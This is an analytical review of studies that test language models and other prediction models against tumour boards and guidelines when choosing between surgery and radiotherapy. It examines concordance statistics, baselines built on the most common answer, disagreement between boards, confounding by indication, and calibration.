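The full study covered 101 consecutive adult cases that an Italian hospital's neuro-oncology board discussed between May 2024 and May 2025. Of these, 52 were glioblastomas, 24 were meningiomas, 15 were low-grade gliomas and 10 were rarer tumours. Every patient was a candidate for radiotherapy after surgery, so the question was whether to irradiate. The results therefore don't show how well the model chooses between surgery and radiotherapy.

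For each case, the team entered a short summary of the patient's age, sex, general condition, tumour type, earlier treatment and scan findings. They then asked the model whether to give radiotherapy and, if so, to what area and at what dose. The model was a version of GPT-4 trained on text up to October 2023, and OpenAI has since released several successors. An experienced radiation oncologist from outside the board answered the same question from the same summary, without seeing the board's answer or the model's.

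| Comparison | Concordance | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and the board | 76% | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT-4 and the specialist | 79% | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT-4 and the guidelines (clear cases only) | 77% | 0.42 |
| Specialist and the board | 90% | 0.72 |

The specialist's result is the most useful benchmark for the model. A board has information that a summary leaves out, such as the scans and often the patient's wishes, so even a perfect reader of the summary would sometimes disagree with the board. The specialist also had only the summary, but matched the board in 90% of cases. Missing information therefore can't explain the 14-point gap between the specialist and the model, though another specialist might have matched the board more or less often.

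The kappas need more caution than the percentages. The chance agreement behind each kappa is (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa). For ChatGPT-4 and the board, that is (0.76 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606), or about 39%. For the specialist and the board, it is about 64%. Both comparisons involve the same board, the same patients and, according to the paper's methods, yes-or-no answers. With only two possible answers, chance agreement can fall below 50% only if one source mostly answers yes and the other mostly answers no. Two sources that agree in 76% of cases can't differ that much, so their chance agreement must be at least 47%, which limits kappa to about 0.55. The reported 0.606 therefore cannot come from a yes-or-no table.

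Judging from how often the model recommended radiotherapy and the direction of its disagreements, the board appears to have recommended radiotherapy for roughly half the patients. If so, kappa would be about 0.53 for the model and about 0.80 for the specialist, and the gap between them would be wider than the published figures suggest.

In 18 of its 24 disagreements with the board, the model recommended radiotherapy and the board did not. Tini and colleagues call this an overtreatment bias and give small, symptomless meningiomas in elderly patients as an example. But the model undertreated compared with the guidelines, which recommended radiotherapy for every patient the model selected and for 14 more. Both results are possible because the board often withheld radiotherapy that the guidelines recommended.

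Only seven of the 18 "overtreated" patients appear in the paper's counts for cases without clear guidelines. In the cases with clear guidelines, the model never recommended radiotherapy unless the guidelines did. Allowing for a few patients missing from the subgroup counts, the guidelines also recommended radiotherapy for at least five and perhaps 11 of the 18. Whether the model overtreated these patients depends on whether the board was right to depart from the guidelines, which a concordance figure can't show.

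The study's most surprising result is that the model did best on the hardest cases. It matched the board in 91% of cases with no relevant guidelines and conflicting evidence, compared with 71% of cases with partial evidence. However, the 91% is ten cases out of 11, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to nearly 100%. The paper also reports 61, 26 and 14 cases at its three levels of difficulty, but its percentages fit only 60, 24 and 11, which leaves six patients unaccounted for. The comparison with the easy cases is even weaker, because the model was compared with the guidelines in those cases, not with the board.

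Concordance was highest for glioblastoma (82%), for which radiotherapy after surgery is standard. It was about 70% for both meningioma and low-grade glioma, for which observation is more often an option. Even when the model and a human expert both recommended radiotherapy, the recommended treatments sometimes differed. In 45 such cases, the model's target area matched the expert's in two-thirds. Where the model gave a clear dose, it was acceptable in 82% of cases.

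### Tests nearer to the choice between surgery and radiotherapy

For vestibular schwannoma, a board chooses between surgery, radiotherapy and observation. Sales, Gizaw and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Interpreting MRI Reports and Recommending Treatment*, compared the chatbots GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Microsoft's Bing Copilot with the skull-base board at Freiburg's university hospital. They took the MRI reports of 35 consecutive patients, deleted the conclusions and replaced every mention of the diagnosis with "lesion". In January 2025, they entered the reports into each chatbot and asked for a diagnosis and a treatment.

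| | Correct diagnosis | Same treatment as the board | 95% confidence interval for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34 of 35 | 20 of 35 (57.1%) | 41% to 72% |
| Gemini | 31 of 35 | 16 of 35 (45.7%) | 31% to 62% |
| Bing | 30 of 35 | 11 of 35 (31.4%) | 19% to 48% |

All three models were far better at naming the tumour than at matching the board's treatment. The lower treatment scores partly reflect vague answers. Bing gave general information about treatment instead of a recommendation for the patient in 23 cases, Gemini in 18 and GPT-4 in eight. If the graders counted all of these as mismatches, Bing matched the board in 11 of its 12 specific recommendations, Gemini in 16 of 17 and GPT-4 in only 20 of 27. The ranking in the table may therefore reflect how often each model gave a specific recommendation more than how good its advice was. When the team asked directly whether the patient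 should have surgery, Bing gave no answer in 15 cases and Gemini in six. GPT-4 always answered. It recommended surgery for 26 of the 35 patients, and its answer matched the board's decision in 21.

The test was also harder than a board's task because an MRI report describes the tumour but omits most of what decides the treatment of a small one, including the patient's hearing, general health and preferences. In *Microsurgical Outcomes in 1000 Patients With Cerebellopontine Angle Tumors*, a surgical series from one centre, patients who did not have surgery were considerably older and had smaller tumours than those who did. The same paper describes many decisions about vestibular schwannoma as having more than one reasonable choice. Its surgeons tell patients whether each option is recommended, reasonable, or possible but not recommended. A study that accepts only the board's final choice therefore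 counts a reasonable alternative as wrong.

*ChatGPT's Performance in Spinal Metastasis Cases* (Heisinger, Salzmann and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT-4 with five spine surgeons from three centres. The team drew five cases at random from 114 published case reports and removed the treatment each patient had received. For each case, the model and each surgeon filled in a form with 20 yes-or-no boxes. The model matched the majority of the surgeons on 73 of the 100 answers.

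That figure covers not only surgery and radiotherapy but also painkillers, physiotherapy, counselling and end-of-life care, on which agreement is easier. Heisinger and colleagues measured agreement among all six respondents with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It was 0.73 for drug treatment of the cancer, 0.52 for radiotherapy and only 0.22 for surgery. Removing ChatGPT barely changed the figure for surgery, so the surgeons disagreed among themselves about whether and how to operate. For one patient, the respondents split evenly on each of resection, decompression and stabilisation, and ChatGPT ticked all three, along with radiosurgery.

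The model also tended to add treatments. In ten of the 100 boxes it disagreed with every surgeon who answered, and in nine of those it had ticked yes. Four of the five surgeons correctly guessed which form came from ChatGPT, and all five mentioned its generalised statements. They still gave the form a median approval of 7 out of 10, the same as the median for all the forms. The study covered five patients and had no radiation oncologist among the raters, so it can't show how a full tumour board would have judged the advice.

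Newer models have had similar difficulty with the details of spine surgery, though the evidence comes from patients without tumours. The review *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery* describes a test on 90 published cases of minimally invasive surgery. Kappa with the experts on whether to operate was 0.415 for ChatGPT-5 Pro and 0.587 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell to 0.146 and 0.245 on which type of operation to perform. Choosing between separation surgery and a more complete removal for a spinal metastasis is also a decision about the type of operation.

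The same review covers a study of spinal cord stimulation, an implanted treatment for chronic pain. The expert team recommended it for 91% of 93 patients, while GPT-4 recommended it for 46%. In the Italian study, by contrast, GPT-4 recommended more treatment than the board did, so a hospital can't assume that a model that overtreats in one setting will overtreat in another.

### When one answer dominates

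ChatGPT-4 matched guidelines in 77% of the 60 cases that Tini and colleagues checked against them, but always recommending radiotherapy would have matched in 87% (52 cases). Some of the laryngeal cancer network's scores were also inflated because one answer was much more common than the others.

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with more recent models in cancers of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas. The team gave four models summaries of 107 consecutive cases from a South Korean hospital and asked each model to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, monitoring and further tests. The board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 patients, surgery for 25 and radiotherapy for only one. The team entered each summary four times, in separate sessions, between November 2025 and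 May 2026.

| | Matches with the board, first answer | Kappa, first answer | Average concordance over four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "chemotherapy" | 77 of 107 (72.0%) | 0 | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78 of 107 (72.9%) | 0.434 | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 of 107 (68.2%) | 0.369 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72 of 107 (67.3%) | 0.286 | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 of 107 (48.6%) | 0.115 | 59.3% |

These percentages are comparable because they all refer to the same 107 patients. Only GPT-4o beat the fixed reply on the first answer, by one patient, and only Gemini 3 Pro beat it on the average of four rounds, by less than half a percentage point. Jo and colleagues also report how often each model's most frequent answer matched the board, with figures up to 74.5%. These figures leave out five to ten cases in which a model had no single most frequent answer, so they are not comparable with the 72.0%.

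The fixed reply of "chemotherapy" matches the board in 72% of cases because the board chose chemotherapy that often. This is the agreement expected by chance, so the fixed reply has a kappa of 0. All four models have a kappa above 0, which means their answers depended to some extent on the patient. GPT-5.2 has lower concordance than the fixed reply but would still be more useful, because following the fixed reply would deny an operation to all 25 patients for whom the board chose one.

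Agreement on the surgical patients is more relevant to a decision about surgery than overall concordance is. Jo and colleagues measure it with the F1-score, which combines the share of the board's surgical patients that the model also picked with the share of the model's surgical patients that the board also picked. The F1-score was 0.40 to 0.52 for surgery, compared with 0.62 to 0.84 for chemotherapy. A model would score 0.52, for instance, if it picked 25 patients for surgery and only 13 of them were among the board's 25. Overall concordance largely hides this weakness because most of the patients needed chemotherapy.

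When the team entered the same summary again, Gemini 3 Pro changed its first recommendation in an average of 13% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 30%. Gemini 3 Pro matched the board in between 67% and 75% of cases, depending on the round. A study that enters each case once captures only one of these results, and its ranking of the models may depend on which one. By contrast, when Tini and colleagues repeated all their cases after 30 days, ChatGPT-4 gave the same answer in 100 of 101. Their question had two possible answers instead of five, which may explain part of the difference.

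### What counts as a match

Concordance also depends on how finely researchers divide the treatments. Jo and colleagues classified each plan by its first treatment. If a model recommended chemotherapy followed by surgery and the board recommended immediate surgery, they counted a mismatch, although both plans included an operation. For a brain metastasis, the same rule would count "resection, then radiosurgery to the cavity" and "resection, then observation" as a match, although only the first includes radiotherapy.

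Agreement rates varied widely in two German-language studies of head and neck cancer. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested AI advice at a working tumour board. One small model agreed with the board in 94% of 17 cases on whether treatment should aim at a cure, but in only 35% on the first treatment to give. An earlier study, *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models*, used 25 simulated cases and reported concordance of 84% for ChatGPT-4o and 92% for Llama 3. The gap between the two studies may be due to the simulated cases, which are usually tidier than real ones, to the different models tested, or to both.

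Pooling tumour sites can also obscure the result. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a blinded comparison at a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, which found moderate to high concordance in 106 cases. The AI recommendations came from either GPT-4 or GPT-5. The cases covered 21 tumour sites, an average of about five per site, which is too few to show whether the advice was reliable for any one kind of tumour.

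High concordance can also result from how researchers construct the standard. In *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management*, Dindelegan, Poupel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in July 2026 on 86 patients at a Romanian hospital. Across eight decisions per patient, the overall match was 90.8%.

| Decision | Concordance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy | 100% | 1.00 |
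| Endocrine therapy | 100% | 1.00 |
| Targeted therapy or immunotherapy | 100% | 1.00 |
| Surgery to the armpit | 93.0% | 0.86 |
| Breast-conserving surgery or mastectomy | 87.2% | 0.74 |
| Chemotherapy before surgery | 83.7% | 0.67 |
| Oncoplastic technique | 82.6% | 0.65 |
| Breast reconstruction | 80.2% | 0.60 |

The model's 100% on radiotherapy can't be compared directly with its lower score on surgery, because the team used a different standard for each. For surgery, the standard was the operation the patient actually had. For radiotherapy and drug treatment, the researchers derived it from international guidelines, and the coordinating breast surgeon confirmed it. The prompt also told GPT-5.5 to follow international guidelines, and the model could search the web. The 100% therefore shows that the model applied guidelines as the researchers did, not that it would have matched a board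 that sometimes departs from them, as the Italian board did.

Dindelegan and colleagues warn about the agreement figure for chemotherapy before surgery. The case summaries mentioned any such treatment the patient had already received, which gave the model a strong hint about the answer. Its recommendation still differed from the board's in 14 of 86 cases.

Agreement was lower on surgery, averaging 85.8% over the four surgical decisions. This difference is probably real, although some of it must reflect local habits. Whether a surgeon can preserve or rebuild a breast depends on anatomy, skill and the patient's wishes, little of which fits into a summary. Resection of a brain metastasis presents the same problem because the surgeon judges the route to the tumour from the scan. More of the radiotherapy decisions about the brain follow from facts that a report normally contains, such as the number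 and size of the tumours, though not all of these decisions are simple.

Research on brain metastases suggests the same. *Large language models standardize the interpretation of complex oncology guidelines* (2025) compared how medical experts and language models judged the strength of guidelines' treatment recommendations and the quality of the supporting evidence. An abstract in the congress book of the European radiotherapy society, ESTRO (2026), reports that models in its team's earlier analysis followed brain metastasis guidelines more consistently than human raters, particularly on questions that needed no interpretation. Reading a guideline correctly is useful, but it is much easier than deciding whether a particular patient is an exception.

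### Boards disagree with one another

All of these studies treat one group's decision as the correct answer, but another group might have decided differently. A trial in soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, measured how often that happens. Its organisers sent the same five cases to the tumour boards of 21 specialist centres in Germany and Austria. In February 2025, Li, Kalisa and colleagues then gave the cases to four language models, running each model 21 times per case to match the number of centres (*The imitation game*, 2025).

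| Case | Different plans among 21 boards | Boards that chose the most common plan | Boards that chose the same plan as Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Liposarcoma in the groin | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 2. Liposarcoma at the shoulder blade | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| 3. Recurrent liposarcoma behind the abdomen | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| 4. Slow-growing liposarcoma behind the abdomen | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 5. Rhabdomyosarcoma behind the knee | 18 | 2 | At most 1 |

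The boards had the same reports and images, yet a majority chose the same plan in only two of the five cases. For the tumour behind the knee, 21 boards proposed 18 different plans. Many of these differed in the order or combination of treatments, not in whether to operate. When Li and colleagues grouped treatment before and after surgery together, support for the most common plan in case 1 rose from three boards to ten.

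In Case 4, all four models recommended resection alone in each of their 21 runs, as did 11 of the 21 tumour boards. With the same 84 answers, a concordance study would have found complete agreement at any of those 11 hospitals and none at the other ten.

The case also shows that a model can be consistent without agreeing with any of the boards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same recommendation every time it was run on a given case, partly because the team had set it to vary its answers as little as possible. In case 1, it recommended radiotherapy followed by surgery all 21 times, although no board had chosen that plan. The boards' most common plan for that patient included regional hyperthermia, which heats the tumour and is available only at some hospitals. A board's recommendation depends partly on the equipment it has, which a case summary may not mention.

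Sarcoma boards may disagree more than brain tumour boards, because sarcoma is rarer and its treatment often combines several methods. Even so, brain tumour boards do not simply apply a common rule. *Low tumour burden is associated with observation after surgery* analyses a registry of patients with grade 2 gliomas, a slow-growing type of brain tumour. The researchers ranked treatments by intensity, from observation to combined radiotherapy and chemotherapy, and calculated how closely the rankings corresponded, where 1 is perfect correspondence and 0 is none. The figure was 0.58 between guidelines and the boards' advice, and 0.73 between the boards' advice and the treatment patients received.

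These correlations show that guidelines, board advice and actual treatment are three different standards, although they do not give the share of patients whose treatment matched. A model that followed the guidelines perfectly would still disagree with these boards about some patients, and one trained to imitate the treatment given would disagree about others, including patients who declined the board's advice.

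Agreement may also depend on which specialists set the standard. *Identification of key elements in MRI reporting of intracranial meningiomas*, a survey of experts across Germany, found that in MRI reports, neurosurgeons put more weight on calcification and on whether the tumour involved arteries, veins or nerves, while radiation oncologists cared more about the tumour's brightness on one type of MRI image and about changes caused by earlier treatment. These are preferences about reports, so they don't show that either specialty favours its own treatment. But the details included matter when a language model has only the report to work from. If the radiologist has left out the veins around a meningioma, the model has no basis for judging how dangerous it would be to remove.

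Several of the tests relied on one specialty for at least part of their standard. Heisinger and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with the majority opinion of spine surgeons alone. In the Romanian study, a breast surgeon confirmed the radiotherapy answers. If specialists do favour the treatment they provide, a model's score would partly reflect whether its recommendations lean the same way. A fairer test would have neurosurgeons and radiation oncologists answer each case separately before the board meets. It could then report how closely the model agrees with each group and how closely the two groups agree with each other.

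Disagreement was more common in some groups of patients than in others. In 17 of the 107 Korean cases, all four models' first answers differed from the board's. This never happened among the 31 patients whose tumours were anatomically impossible to remove. It was more common when the board had recorded low confidence in its decision, but only seven decisions had that label, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* found a similar pattern in 30 cases. The model was more likely to depart from the guidelines when the board did, and there was only one case in which the model departed substantially while the board followed them fully.

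A mismatch in a clear-cut case is therefore more worrying than one in a disputed case. A model that recommended radiotherapy alone for a spine that can no longer bear load would almost certainly be wrong, whichever board reviewed the case. But if it recommended radiosurgery for an accessible 2 cm brain metastasis that the board chose to remove, we would need evidence about how patients fare after each treatment to tell which recommendation was right.

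## Can a model be shown to pick the treatment with the better outcome?

Comparing hospital records of patients who had surgery with those of patients who had radiotherapy can mislead researchers testing a model's recommendations, because doctors chose who got each treatment. If doctors operate mainly on patients who would have lived longer anyway, surgery will look better than it is. Statisticians call this confounding by indication. It can distort both a model's estimate of a treatment effect and the test that researchers use to check the estimate.

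### How a useless rule can appear to save lives

In an invented example, a hospital treats 200 patients with a brain metastasis, 100 fit and 100 frail. Surgeons operate on 80 of the fit patients and 20 of the frail ones, and the rest have radiotherapy. Two-year survival is 60% in fit patients and 30% in frail ones, whichever treatment they have.

| | Alive two years after surgery | Alive two years after radiotherapy |
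|---|---|---|
| Fit | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Frail | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All patients | 54 of 100 (54%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

The bottom row shows a gain of 18 percentage points from surgery, although the two treatments work equally well. The gain appears because 80% of the surgical patients were fit, compared with 20% of the radiotherapy patients.

Suppose a developer offers a model that recommends surgery for everyone, without using any information about the patient. A common test compares patients whose treatment matched the recommendation with patients whose treatment did not. In this example, 54% of the patients whose treatment matched survived, compared with 36% of the others. That corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.60 (ln 0.54 / ln 0.36), or a death rate about 40% lower.

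If the hospital recorded fitness, a statistician can remove the false gain. One method uses the propensity score, a patient's probability of having surgery given the recorded facts. It is 80% for a fit patient and 20% for a frail one. Each patient then counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the treatment they had:

1. A fit surgical patient counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 patients and a frail surgical patient as 1 / 0.2 = 5. The surgical group becomes 100 fit and 100 frail patients.
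2. The radiotherapy group also becomes 100 fit and 100 frail patients, because its weights are the other way round.
3. Survival is now 45% in both groups, and the difference is zero.

If nobody recorded fitness, every patient has the same propensity score of 50%, so the weights change nothing and the 18 points remain. Even with 200,000 such patients, the analysis would give the same wrong answer with a very narrow confidence interval.

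Real patients differ in the same way. *Surgery Versus Stereotactic Radiotherapy in Patients over 75 Years* covers 389 people treated for early lung tumours in Marseille. The surgical patients had better general condition, fewer other illnesses and better lung function. For brain metastases, the direction of the bias is harder to guess. ASTRO and ASCO's *Treatment for Brain Metastases* (2021), a guideline from two American cancer societies, says that patients with uncontrolled cancer elsewhere are less likely to benefit from surgery, and that patients with large tumours pressing on the brain probably benefit. Doctors who follow it will operate on people with better-controlled cancer but more dangerous brain tumours. The better-controlled cancer makes surgery look better than it is, while the more dangerous tumours make it look worse.

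### A test on low-grade glioma

*Reasoning and causal inference regarding surgical options for patients with low-grade gliomas* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) judged a model by comparing patients who had the treatment it recommended with patients who did not. The model chooses between gross total resection, which removes all the visible tumour, and subtotal resection, which leaves some behind. It does not compare surgery with radiotherapy, but developers could use the same method for that choice.

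The team used data on 2,840 adults with grade 2 glioma from SEER, a US cancer registry. Of these, 1,595 had a gross total resection and 1,245 had a subtotal one. The inputs included age, sex, marital status, income and region, as well as the tumour's size, location and type.

The model has three connected neural networks. The first condenses each patient's features into a shorter set of numbers. It is trained to keep those numbers similar across the two surgical groups, which reduces the influence of recorded differences between the groups. The other two predict survival, one for each operation. For each patient, the model estimates when the risk of death would reach 50% after each operation and recommends the operation with the later time.

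Zhu and colleagues held back 703 patients for testing. Those who had the operation the model recommended died of brain cancer at a lower rate than those who had the other one (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.85). Five-year survival was 79% with the recommended operation and 65% with the other. They conclude that following the model can reduce the risk of death by 36%.

The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

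| | Model recommended gross total | Model recommended subtotal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had gross total resection | 341 | 51 | 392 |
| Had subtotal resection | 272 | 39 | 311 |
| Total | 613 | 90 | 703 |

The model recommended gross total resection for 87% of the patients, so it came close to recommending it for everyone. About 90% of the patients who "followed" the advice had a gross total resection (341 of 380), while 84% of those who did not had a subtotal resection (272 of 323). The hazard ratio of 0.64 therefore largely compares the two operations.

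That comparison is confounded. In the full dataset, 22.2% of patients died of brain cancer after gross total resection and 27.6% after subtotal resection. The survival difference was statistically significant before Zhu and colleagues weighted the patients by propensity score (p = 0.001) but not afterwards (p = 0.185). They attribute this to selection bias. However, they describe no such adjustment for the 0.64, so we can't tell how much of the apparent benefit would remain after one.

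The type of operation recorded also depends partly on what happens during surgery. A surgeon may plan to remove the whole tumour but stop because it has grown into an area that controls speech. The registry then records a subtotal resection, and the tumour's position may worsen the patient's outlook whatever the surgeon does. The registry also lacked brain scans and two genetic markers that strongly predict survival in glioma.

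The best evidence for the model comes from the 90 patients for whom it recommended subtotal resection. Among them, patients who instead had a gross total resection died at about four times the rate of those who had the recommended operation (hazard ratio 3.99, 95% confidence interval 1.63 to 9.82). This runs against the general pattern in the registry, so the usual selection of healthier patients for gross total resection does not explain it. But the group is small, and the result was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. For patients advised to have a gross total resection, the hazard ratio favoured that operation (0.20) when the analysis included the training data, but there was no such benefit in the test patients alone.

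Some inputs that influenced the recommendation are also hard to justify medically. Higher income and treatment in the eastern United States made the model more likely to recommend gross total resection, while treatment in the south made it more likely to recommend subtotal resection. A tumour's response to surgery is unlikely to depend on region, so these inputs more likely reflect differences in hospitals or access to care.

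The team tried several other models on the same data. A standard Cox regression ranked patients by survival much better than a neural network called DeepSurv did. Yet patients who had the operation the Cox model recommended died at a higher rate than those who did not (hazard ratio 1.62), while patients who had the one DeepSurv recommended died at a lower rate (0.77). A model can therefore predict survival accurately and still score poorly on this test. A good score does not guarantee good advice either, because a model that recommended subtotal resection to most patients would tend to score above 1 for the same reason that one recommending gross total resection scores below 1.

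*Development of PDAC diagnosis and prognosis evaluation models based on machine learning* makes the same comparison in pancreatic cancer, and reports a median survival of 228 days for patients whose surgery matched the recommendation and 187.5 days for those whose surgery did not. *Personalized Treatment Recommendation System in Head and Neck Cancer* instead compares how often the model recommended each treatment with how often patients received it. This can show that a model's recommendations differ from normal practice, but not that patients would do better if doctors followed them.

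### Direct comparisons of surgery and radiotherapy

Data from a randomised trial can still give a confounded comparison of surgery and radiosurgery for brain metastases. *Stereotactic radiosurgery comparable to surgical resection for local control of brain metastases* (Healio, 2018) covered an exploratory analysis of patients from the EORTC trial, which did not randomise the choice between the two treatments. The researchers called their analysis the largest direct comparison of the two. Radiosurgery controlled the treated tumours better at first, but its advantage shrank over time. A model trained on these patients would need to correct for how doctors chose between the treatments, and its recommendation might also depend on whether its developers measured tumour control early or late.

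Much larger datasets exist for early-stage lung cancer, where the choice is similar. Surgeons can remove all or part of a lobe of the lung, or radiation oncologists can give stereotactic body radiotherapy, the equivalent of radiosurgery outside the brain. According to *Development of a multi-feature-combined model*, about 30% of patients do not have surgery, mostly because of severe heart or lung disease, so confounding by indication is strong. Randomised trials could avoid this confounding, but those comparing the two treatments closed early because too few patients joined, according to *Surgical audience focused on multimodality treatment for lung cancer*.

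Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable AI approach to surgical and radiotherapy interventions*, trained models on 26,566 patients from the SEER registry. Of these, 15,636 had a whole lobe removed, 4,628 had a smaller resection and 6,302 had radiotherapy. The best model combined many decision trees and predicted whether a patient would be alive at one, three and five years. Its AUC on patients held back from training rose from 0.75 at one year to 0.85 at five.

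Treatment was one of the inputs, and the team compared treatments using SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among its inputs. They concluded that removing the lobe (lobectomy) worked best for tumours smaller than 1.5 cm and for those of 3.5 to 5 cm, but that radiotherapy and smaller resections seemed slightly better for tumours in between. They also concluded that radiotherapy was preferable for adenocarcinoma and lobectomy for squamous cell carcinoma.

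These conclusions are weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The inputs did not include lung function, heart disease or general condition, which are among the main factors in choosing radiotherapy. SHAP shows how the model used the treatment input, so if radiotherapy patients were sicker in ways the registry did not record, the model will attribute part of their higher death rate to radiotherapy. Zhu and colleagues warn that confounding can seriously distort estimates from a model that takes treatment as an ordinary input. An AUC of 0.85 does not rule out this error, because a model can rank patients' risks well and still be wrong about the effect of treatment.

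The survival data are also hard to reconcile. The table of patient characteristics lists 4,589 of the 15,636 lobectomy patients (29%) as surviving for a year or less, but *Development of a multi-feature-combined model* cites a five-year survival of 73% after surgery. The table may count some patients with short follow-up as deaths. If it does, and the models used the same labels, they learned partly to predict which patients had been followed for less time.

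A Dutch study by the ESLUNG group (2026), *Stage I non-small cell lung cancer*, used conventional statistics instead of an AI model to examine which patients live longer after keyhole lobectomy than after radiotherapy. It included 2,183 patients treated between 2014 and 2016 and weighted them by propensity score.

| Patients | Hazard ratio for death, lobectomy compared with radiotherapy | 95% confidence interval |
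|---|---|---|
| Earlier heart attack or heart failure | 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.82 |
| Neither | 1.09 | 0.70 to 1.67 |
| Both lung function measures at least 80% of normal | 0.61 | 0.30 to 1.26 |
| One or both below 80% | 1.50 | 0.95 to 2.36 |

The lung result makes sense, since a patient with weak lungs tolerates losing a lobe less well. The two lung groups differed statistically (p = 0.04), though neither group's interval rules out equal survival after the two treatments. The heart result is more surprising because heart disease makes an operation riskier. Surgery may have helped these patients, or surgeons may have operated only on those whose heart disease was mild. Heart failure was recorded only as present or absent, so the data cannot distinguish the two explanations. The ESLUNG group call for other studies to check both findings before anyone relies on them.

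### Patients who could only have had one treatment

Weighting and matching work only if some patients of each type had surgery and others had radiotherapy, a condition statisticians call overlap. If surgeons in the invented hospital had never operated on a frail patient, there would be no surgical outcomes for frail patients to weight or match.

An imitation model is useful for checking overlap, because its prediction of the doctors' choice is a propensity score. *Real-world Decision-making Process for Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy Versus Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2024) describes such a model, based on 1,291 patients with stage I lung cancer. When a model of this type predicts a 98% chance of surgery for a patient, the records contain few similar patients who had radiotherapy, so any estimate of how radiotherapy would have worked for that patient depends heavily on assumptions.

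Researchers can restrict the comparison to patients who might have had either treatment. In the Marseille study, matching kept 127 of the 288 surgical patients and 85 of the 101 radiotherapy patients. This made the groups similar on the matched characteristics, but the result gives little information about the 177 patients left out. *Comparison of Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy and Surgery for Stage I Lung Cancer* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2025) used overlap weighting, which weights each patient by the probability of having had the other treatment. In the invented hospital, a fit surgical patient would count as 0.2 and a frail one as 0.8, which leaves the equivalent of 16 fit and 16 frail patients in each group. This method gives the most weight to the patients doctors were most undecided about, for whom a recommendation would also be most useful.

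Data from real patients cannot show how badly a model can fail without overlap, because the true individual effect is unknown. In *Estimating heterogeneous survival treatment effect in observational data using machine learning*, Hu, Ji and Li (2020) therefore compared 12 methods on simulated patients whose outcomes under both treatments were known. The best method used many small decision trees. With weak overlap, its 95% intervals contained the true effect about 92% of the time for patients equally likely to have either treatment, but only about 50% of the time for those almost certain to have one of them. These figures, from simulations of 5,000 patients, were nearly the same with 500, so collecting more records of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

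Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of missing information by generating data in which five features affected both treatment and survival, then hiding some of them from the models. Even with good overlap, hiding one feature multiplied the best method's typical error by about 2.6 in one set of simulations, and hiding three multiplied it by more than five. The machine learning methods were still far more accurate than conventional regression. They modelled complicated relationships in the data better, but could not make up for the missing features.

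### External validation and calibration

Researchers can at least check the separate predictions for surgery and radiotherapy, preferably on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Ding and colleagues describe 11,927 later patients as an external cohort, but these patients came from the same registry, so they tested the model on a later period, not on new hospitals. The cohort could also provide little evidence about five-year survival, because the patients were diagnosed between 2019 and 2021 and the team submitted the paper in February 2025, when only those diagnosed by February 2020 could have completed five years of follow-up.

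*Radiomics-based prediction of local control in patients with brain metastases* (Buchner, Kofler and colleagues, 2024) is a better example. All the patients had a brain metastasis removed, followed by stereotactic radiotherapy to the cavity. The model predicts local failure, so it could supply the surgical half of a comparison. The team trained it on 253 patients from Munich and Zurich and tested it on 99 from five other centres in Germany and Switzerland.

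Radiomics turns a scan into numbers that describe a tumour's shape, brightness and texture. Buchner and colleagues extracted 104 such features from the tumour and 104 from the swelling around it. They discarded those that changed too much when a computer drew the outlines instead of a person, and eventually used seven of the rest. They added each patient's age and general condition, the type of cancer and the tumour's location.

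The performance measure was the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gave the higher risk to the one whose tumour returned sooner. It does not measure agreement with a tumour board. In the external test, the index was 0.77 for the model and 0.70 for the four clinical facts alone. The confidence intervals, 0.61 to 0.87 and 0.53 to 0.83, overlap widely because only 16 of the 99 patients had a local failure.

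Another result shows that 16 failures are too few to settle much. The volume of the largest metastasis, used alone, also reached 0.77 in the external test, but it had reached only 0.55, close to guessing, in the training hospitals. Volume may matter much more at some hospitals than at others, but more probably one of these figures is partly luck. The paper's most striking figures, local failure at 24 months in 9% of the low-risk group and 74% of the high-risk group, need similar caution because only two of the 23 high-risk patients were still under observation at 20 months.

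A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still give them the wrong probabilities. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have a local failure. Buchner and colleagues' model overestimated the risk in the external test. One likely reason is that the team added artificial failures to the training data because real ones were rare. This raised the ratio of patients with a failure to patients without one from about 1:5 to 1:2.

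This kind of error can reverse a treatment recommendation. Suppose a patient's true risk of local failure is 15% after surgery and 20% after radiosurgery. If the surgical model overestimates everyone's risk by 10 percentage points and the radiosurgery model is accurate, the predictions are 25% and 20%, and radiosurgery appears better. The error would not change the surgical model's concordance index, because it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged.

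Two well-calibrated models can still give a wrong comparison between the treatments. In the invented hospital, a model that predicts 54% survival for every surgical patient and 36% for every radiotherapy patient is calibrated on average for both groups. It estimates a treatment effect of 18 percentage points, but the true effect is zero.

### Measuring predicted benefit

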